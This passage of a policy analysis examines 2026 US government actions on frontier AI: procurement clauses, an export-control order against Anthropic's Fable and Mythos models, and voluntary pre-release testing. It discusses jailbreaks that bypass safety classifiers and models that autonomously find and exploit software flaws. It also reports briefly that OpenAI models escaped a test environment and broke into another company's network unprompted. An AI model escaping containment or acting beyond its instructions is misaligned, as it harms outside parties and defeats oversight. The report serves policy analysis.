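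SpaceX's ownership of xAI could extend that protection to Grok. If the Pentagon found a serious fault in the model, it could tell GenAI.mil's users to switch to Gemini or ChatGPT the same day, but it would still be penalising the company that launches its satellites. There is no public sign that SpaceX has used its launches to get better terms for Grok, but Musk made his threat over Dragon during a quarrel unrelated to spacecraft.

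### The civilian agencies

Civilian agencies began with very low prices. In August and September 2025 the GSA announced that agencies could have ChatGPT or Claude for $1, Gemini for 47 cents and Grok for 42 cents, for periods of roughly a year or more. Each price covered a whole agency rather than a single user. These offers look like the bargain stage of Farrell and Klemperer's "bargain-then-ripoff", so the price agencies pay after the discount ends matters more. But because the competing offers were all nearly free, agencies could try several models before relying on one.

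In March 2026, during the dispute with Anthropic, the GSA proposed a standard clause for its AI contracts that would have required companies to license their systems to the government for any lawful purpose, much as Hegseth had demanded for the military. JD Supra (2026) points out that the draft covered AI that contractors used in their work as well as AI they sold to the government. A company hired to write a report could therefore have had to check the terms of its own software. The draft also banned AI components made or controlled by non-US entities.

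Industry objected, and in June the GSA published a revised version without that ban. The Professional Services Council (PSC), an association of contractors, welcomed a narrower licence and better protection for companies' intellectual property. However, it thought the clause still claimed too much data for the government and placed unworkable duties on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download (PSC, 2026). Will (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the requirement that models follow the administration's "unbiased AI principles".

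The GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that it now applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of what the government buys and handles government data directly. Companies keep their existing technology and any general improvements to their models. They must make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, rather than follow detailed rules on bias. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that they may not train models on government data without permission and must report relevant security incidents within 72 hours.

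Industry did not get everything it wanted. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the clause still overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service. A usage restriction found only in a developer's standard terms would therefore not apply where it conflicted with the clause. The effect of this override depends on how broadly the clause allows the government to use the model.

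The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. The GSA adopted it through a class deviation, which lets an agency change the terms for a whole group of contracts before it makes a formal rule. Formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment. Some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the result but worried about how it would work in practice (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Even so, the GSA had published two drafts and changed both after objections, whereas Hegseth had issued his requirement as an order.

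### Buying terms and making policy

Tillipman's objection to "regulation by contract" applies to both the Pentagon and the GSA, since neither needed a vote in Congress. The reply is that any customer may decide what to buy. The D.C. Circuit accepted this when it treated "all lawful uses" as a contract term that the Pentagon could insist on. If the government accepted every developer's restrictions, policy would still be made without legislation, but by private companies.

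This reply is convincing for terms about the government's own data, such as where a company may store it. It is weaker when a term affects how a company trains a model it also sells to the public. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued model contract language requiring AI to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that suppliers may have 15 business days to respond to a complaint about a model's output. A large developer can make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. A smaller one may find it cheaper to train a single model that satisfies its biggest customer and sell that model to everyone else.

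The "any lawful use" term makes little difference where the law is clear and courts enforce it, because the Pentagon has to obey the law anyway. It matters most where Congress has not yet decided how the law should deal with AI, because it lets the Pentagon go ahead with a use until Congress acts. Axios judged in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. A buyer's freedom to choose its terms is a good reason to let the Pentagon reject a supplier's restrictions, but not to leave the limits on surveillance to contract negotiations.

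OpenAI and the Pentagon wrote their rule on purchased data over a weekend, and it binds only them. Google and xAI have published no equivalent. A military analyst's permission to search purchased records about Americans with AI may therefore depend on which company's model the analyst uses.

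## The June 2026 export control order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreigners, and within hours the company switched them off for everyone. The department was acting as a regulator, whereas the Pentagon had acted as a dissatisfied customer when it excluded Anthropic earlier in the year. The Commerce Department's order affected people around the world who had no connection to the US government.

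### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers break in. When Anthropic announced the first of these models in April, it wrote that the model had taken a few weeks to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that the model can also combine several flaws into a complete attack without human help. By June, Mythos had found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of them serious or critical, according to InfoQ (2026). Such counts can include flaws that are hard to exploit, but Mozilla said it had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox after using the model.

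This ability would be as useful to attackers as it is to defenders, so Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their software first. It began with 12 companies and added about 40 more in consultation with US security agencies.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Fable 5 went to the public with them. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, they pass it to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Fable was as capable as Mythos, so the public's access to its hacking capabilities depended on how well the safeguards worked. At the launch Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.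 It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

By then some US officials already distrusted Anthropic's choice of partners. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. Anthropic ended the company's access when the government asked, but the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

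### From the warning to the shutdown

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable in the week of its release. Its researchers found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other developers' models. At least five more companies had contacted officials by Friday morning, according to an Axios report that The Decoder summarises.

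Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source said Anthropic was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. The Decoder instead reports that the 90-minute deadline came after the formal order.

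The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, with civil and criminal penalties for disobeying, according to Bloomberg's account of the text in News Times (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut out Americans as well. Its older models stayed available, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies that had built Fable into their own products to find every connection to it and switch to something else.

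Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Two days later Politico reported that a deal was in preparation.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Fable remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again worldwide the next day.

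### The legal basis

US export controls cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls. It can publish a rule for everyone, or use an is-informed letter to privately notify one company that a named item needs an export licence, effective immediately.

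BIS has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that these letters often precede public rules. Officials had some reason to suspect the customers in those letters, whereas Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The regulation suits a letter that takes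 effect immediately, but it concerns a few countries. The statutory provision is broader, although it applies to technologies the government has identified through a slower process.

#### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. For example, an engineer in California who gives controlled chip designs to a French colleague is treated as having exported them to France.

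This rule fits a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. But someone who uses Fable over the internet only sends requests to a server and gets answers back, without ever receiving the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a control on weights alone would have applied only to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the fault.

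BIS said in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server is not an export. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Its passage suggests that many members thought BIS lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt.

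The first of the government's two main replies is that a foreign developer could ask Fable an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese developers doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a close parallel with ordinary software. With a lot of work, an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export, so it would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

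The second reply, which Rozenshtein discusses, is that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, such as instructions that help someone carry out a cyberattack. This is a better argument, but it would justify controlling only those answers, and Fable also helps people with spreadsheets and essays. To justify cutting off all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Lutnick's letter did not mention individual answers.

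Rozenshtein, who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The government probably had some power to restrict what Fable could tell foreigners about hacking, but its claim to control every foreigner's use of the model was much weaker.

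#### Notice and review

A company that receives an is-informed letter has no right to comment beforehand, and the government does not have to publish the letter. Anthropic could apply for a licence through the usual online system. Otherwise the licence requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

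On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick to explain the decision. In their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence the department had of a military intelligence risk, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

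Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of this at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. Kessler may be right about the letter, but his answer does not settle the members' question about the 2018 act, because Lutnick had also relied on that act's provision for emerging technologies.

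Kessler also said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. That evaluation was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. If the decision was based on that evaluation, CAISI had about a day between Jassy's call and the letter, though it could also draw on pre-release tests of Fable.

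Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in the US with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls.

### The officials' reasons

The government could base much of its case on Anthropic's own warnings. The company had kept Mythos from the public because it considered the model's hacking capabilities too dangerous. Two months later, it sold the public access to the same capabilities, with safeguards. One of Anthropic's largest investors then reported a way to bypass those safeguards. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the bypass gave users "operability of a cyber weapon".

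If that was true, it made sense to act before anyone knew how bad the problem was. Criminals can use a bypass the day they learn of it, and a theft from a bank is harder to reverse than a model's suspension. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also quotes an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. That would justify a delay even if this bypass was minor, because more serious ones might follow.

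In the letter itself, Lutnick instead cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, Freifeld reports for Reuters. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the order to fears about China. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when the two discussed the bypass and the controls.

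Fear of Chinese access would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which lacked Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. It also fits the fact that approved US institutions regained access to Mythos before anyone else. But Lutnick's order did not name the earlier Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered nearly as capable as Mythos 5 and which would also have been useful to a foreign spy.

Officials were also angry about Anthropic's response, having expected more help from a company that talks so much about safety. Sacks said the government had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official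 complained that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. Several of Fox's sources said the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order, which asked developers to cooperate voluntarily on the security of new models.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that there had been no retreat, that executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Freifeld cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

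Both sides may be describing the same conversation fairly accurately. Anthropic could have been willing to fix the fault but unwilling to withdraw the model in the meantime. An official who wanted Fable withdrawn that afternoon would call this a refusal.

The government and Anthropic also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, said the demonstration the company had seen revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

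Anthropic later tested the claim, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could reproduce it. These included Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so an American export control can do little to keep this capability from China.

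Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. They show that Amazon's examples were unremarkable, but they do not rule out that a more skilled person could have got something worse out of Fable by the same route. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told The Decoder's source that the government's reaction was wildly disproportionate. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary of the agency's opinion is accurate, it is awkward for Kessler, who had named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks.

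The evidence so far favours Anthropic on the bypass that Amazon reported. Officials lacked most of this evidence on 12 June, but they could have had it within days if they had first asked for a joint test.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic repaired the fault and promised closer cooperation before Lutnick lifted the controls. It described the terms on 30 June:

- **A new classifier.** It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.
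- **Early access.** Government partners can test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. Anthropic's staff will help them.
- **Information.** Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its new safeguards for testing, and provide its reports on threats before it publishes them.
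- **Research.** It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for government tests and research.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on voluntary security and evaluation rules for the whole industry.

Lutnick's letter that day, which Reuters saw, was less specific. DW reports that he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Some of these commitments were not new, since Anthropic had worked with US agencies on testing for nearly two years.

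Anthropic also began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have argued on 12 June about the score instead of each other's good faith. But a scale written only by developers may be lenient to them, so the government would need a say in it.

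### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

The order's timing invites suspicion because Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Sacks had earlier accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation, and Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that each day proved the Pentagon right to have removed Anthropic. Jassy had warned about every developer's models, but Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

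There is also good evidence of a real security concern. The warning came from an investor with billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic's success, and several other companies repeated it. The NSA wanted controls even though it was beginning to use Mythos itself. The administration had worked with Anthropic on the model since April and had approved its list of partners, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to destroy the company. Anthropic was the only developer that had just released a model whose unrestricted form it called the strongest in the world at cybersecurity. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order, OpenAI limited its own new release at the government's request.

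Officials therefore had a reason to look at Fable first. Their move from a warning to a worldwide order in about a day is harder to explain. The earlier quarrel probably mattered, because officials who already distrusted Anthropic were less likely to believe its claim that the bypass was minor. OpenAI's limited release came through a request, after everyone had seen what happened to Anthropic. The government could have made the charge of favouritism much easier to dismiss by publishing its tests of Fable alongside tests of rival models.

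### Regulation and bargaining

The order resembled ordinary safety regulation, such as a car recall, in some ways. Officials learned that a product had a fault, took the product off the market, had the maker repair it and let it return.

Anthropic had no published test to pass, whereas a car maker can usually read the standard its brakes have to meet. The company had to find out in daily talks what would satisfy the government. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said the two weeks had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much broader aim than keeping the model from foreign spies. Some of Anthropic's promises also went beyond fixing the fault. The new classifier dealt with the bypass, but providing computing power for government research did not make Fable any safer to use in June.

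Fable's return also suggests that nationality was never the main issue. Anthropic reopened the model to users worldwide without announcing any new identity checks. Transformer had argued from the start that the government wanted the model off the market for everyone and used export controls because they were available. Later events fit that view, at least for Fable.

Anthropic was in a weak bargaining position. It had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to go public, while its competitors' models stayed on sale. A lawsuit might have succeeded, but if it had taken as long as the D.C. Circuit case, Fable could have been out of date by the end. This comes close to hold-up, since Anthropic had already spent the money to build and launch the models when the government set its terms. The government also had something to lose, because its agencies and critical infrastructure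 companies were using Mythos to repair their software. That may be why Mythos came back first.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick, in his letter of 26 June, reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. Four days later Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners should get the model. If that means Anthropic waits for approval that no law requires, it is under de facto licensing.

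At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, given that the executive order was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not come forward.

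## US government testing of models before release

The executive order that Bera asked about lets developers choose whether the government tests a model before release. Pre-release testing has been voluntary since the first agreements in 2024. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back a finished model until officials had no further objections, and critics who disagree on most other issues called this a licensing system.

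### The testing agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their models for testing before and after public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the agreements as the first of their kind. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that they are not legally binding.

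Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early in Trump's second term. It remained the government's main tester of unreleased models and published findings on their capabilities. Because the arrangement is voluntary, CAISI can't make a developer hand over a model, postpone a release or fix a fault. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, which sent the export control order to Anthropic in June, is also part of the Commerce Department.

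The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, sees CAISI's lack of power as an advantage. It argues that voluntary testing protects the public without letting officials hold up a model's release to extract political concessions.

In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only days in the job. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would also hand over new models before release, but within a week the announcement had disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross,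 the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect.

Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control over testing. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's role. It had worked with CAISI for nearly two years and had reason to fear that security agencies would be slower and more secretive, so its defense of its own examiner may be less suspicious than it looks.

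### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. He had called off the signing of an earlier draft, which gave the government 90 days to review a model, because he thought it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who had helped persuade Trump to wait, dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days.

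The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to set up this process:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model meets the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
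3. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold.

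Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as a review before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. In principle, a developer and the government could keep a model from the public indefinitely. A company that depends on selling its models widely would have little reason to agree to that unless it feared that refusing would lead to something worse.

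Section 3(c) makes the scheme voluntary by stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order therefore can't be read as a source of licensing power, but departments can still use their powers under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order. Section 3(c) mostly disclaims a power Trump didn't have. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created a compulsory scheme without a statute, and the order cites no particular one.

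The order also gives the NSA an awkward combination of roles. The agency had begun to use Mythos, so it can be a customer of the developers whose models it classifies. Using models should help it judge what they can do. But an intelligence agency also has reasons unrelated to safety to want early access, and the order leaves limits on the government's use of a model to a separate framework.

The Brennan Center asks what would happen if the government and the developer still disagreed when the 30 days ran out, since the order provides no procedure for settling the disagreement. Formally, the developer could release the model anyway, but it would have to consider how the government might respond. The Brennan Center also doubts that the agencies have enough expertise. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies required to set up the process, had lost a third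 of its staff. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role, although the department's CAISI had done this kind of testing since 2024.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing the government its new model, GPT-5.6, for about a month before the planned release. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. By the next day two White House offices, Cairncross's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to offer the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

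The officials' reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" abilities, a source told Axios. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

OpenAI's own results gave officials some grounds for concern. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while generating about a third as much text. When OpenAI tested Sol on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level in its safety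 rules. A skilled attacker might still supply the missing steps. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for releasing it in phases.

The limited preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. It is not entirely clear how much say the government had in choosing them. OpenAI's announcement said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved them, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, write that customers first needed government clearance. TechSpot reports that Altman told his staff the administration would approve customers case by case, which suggests that the journalists are right and OpenAI's announcement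 understated the government's role.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly that the process should not become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer networks. It accepted the restriction as the quickest route to a wide release. The company had thought it might have to stagger the launch, but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

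CAISI then carried out further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI announced that night that GPT-5.6 would come out on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July also quotes a White House official, who denied that the administration had approved anything. The official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

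The preview lasted 13 days, which is short by the standards of most regulators. But Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a developer earns most of its return in the few months before competitors catch up. If a model stays ahead for four months, a 13-day delay takes up about a tenth of that lead. Ball also doubts that anyone would build a $100 billion data centre to serve the hundred or so companies the government might approve.

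### Is it licensing?

The release of GPT-5.6 looks very much like de facto licensing, in which developers wait for approval that no law requires. Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch, but the company waited until officials were satisfied. The White House official was right that OpenAI needed no legal permission, but that is how de facto licensing differs from ordinary licensing.

It is unclear whether one release amounts to a system. Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls on Anthropic recorded the company's agreement to collaborate on future releases. All three leading American developers had therefore involved the government in a release within about two months, though under very different degrees of pressure.

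Ball had predicted this when Trump signed the order. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation published on the day of the limited preview, he complained that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He thought even the administration did not know what precautions would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos.

On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* focuses more on the risk of favouritism. A president who can secretly choose the trusted partners could, for example, give one party's national committee a new model before an election and withhold it from the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the organisation argues that outsiders would be unable to tell if it had.

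The libertarian objection is that informal licensing can be worse than formal licensing. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, dislikes the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process and wouldn't want it copied for AI. But he notes that a drug regulator must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, within limits set by Congress. A formal process for AI would also have to offer public reasons and a chance to appeal, while a developer that receives a phone call from the White House gets none of these protections.

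The order's design adds to the pressure. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that because the benchmark is classified, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. Developers also want a say in which customers get early access. Reddy thinks it unlikely, after what happened to Anthropic, that a developer would decline and the scheme would become irrelevant.

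These critics all want clearer rules but differ on what the rules should be. Londoño wants Congress to limit restrictions to significant risks. The Center for American Progress would let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* instead criticises the order for doing too little. It argues that a benchmark that can detect a dangerous model is what a mandatory system would need, but that Trump stopped short of creating such a system.

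#### The argument from consent

The main defence is that the companies agreed. OpenAI had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both companies had let the government test models since 2024. But while OpenAI offered testing freely, it called letting the government choose customers undesirable, and accepted it two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models off the market. It is hard to call such choices free after Kessler's warning at the July hearing.

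Just Security suggests that the companies may have consented out of self-interest. The order tells agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other outside group, so the largest companies could help write rules that suit them and become the government's preferred partners. If so, they may not much mind the pressure, and smaller competitors would be worse off. This resembles Stigler's account of an industry that acquires its own regulation. OpenAI's public objections suggest that it would still have preferred to launch without restrictions, but it could object to a delay and still support the system as a whole.

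A developer that refused a request and released its model anyway would provide much better evidence about how voluntary the process is.

#### The argument from urgency

The second defence is that officials could not wait for Congress to act. Criminals can use a model that finds and exploits software flaws the day it comes out, while a new law might take years. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's models escaped from their testing environment and broke into the network of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic later confirmed three incidents of its own. These incidents can't have prompted the earlier request to OpenAI, and they happened during testing, before any release, but they make it difficult to dismiss officials' concern as an excuse.

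Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Urgency is a good reason to improvise once, but a weaker one with each later release, because officials have had time to write down what they expect. By August they had written down their expectations but refused to make them public.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by the order's deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and told them it would stay private. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret but does not classify the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't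 mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security storage with restricted access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit a version close to the one they intend to release. A test of an earlier version might miss capabilities or safeguards that the developer adds later.

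The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. This is a strange gap in a system for reviewing models before release, since a developer can withdraw a closed model that proves dangerous but can't recall copies of an open one. Officials may have thought that open models were not yet capable enough to matter, or may not have wanted to slow American companies that compete with Chinese open models.

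Smaller developers had particular reason to complain about the framework's secrecy. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) adds that companies without a briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. The secrecy could therefore leave some models untested.

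In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, sources at companies involved in the talks said they too still did not know how to approach the government, who would review a model or what counted as a covered model. One said the definition amounted to the government telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

### Attempts to see the rules

Five Democratic senators sent nine questions to six senior officials on 3 August in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026). They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked what standards the administration used, which laws it relied on and which officials made the decisions. They also asked how a company could present technical evidence and appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger.

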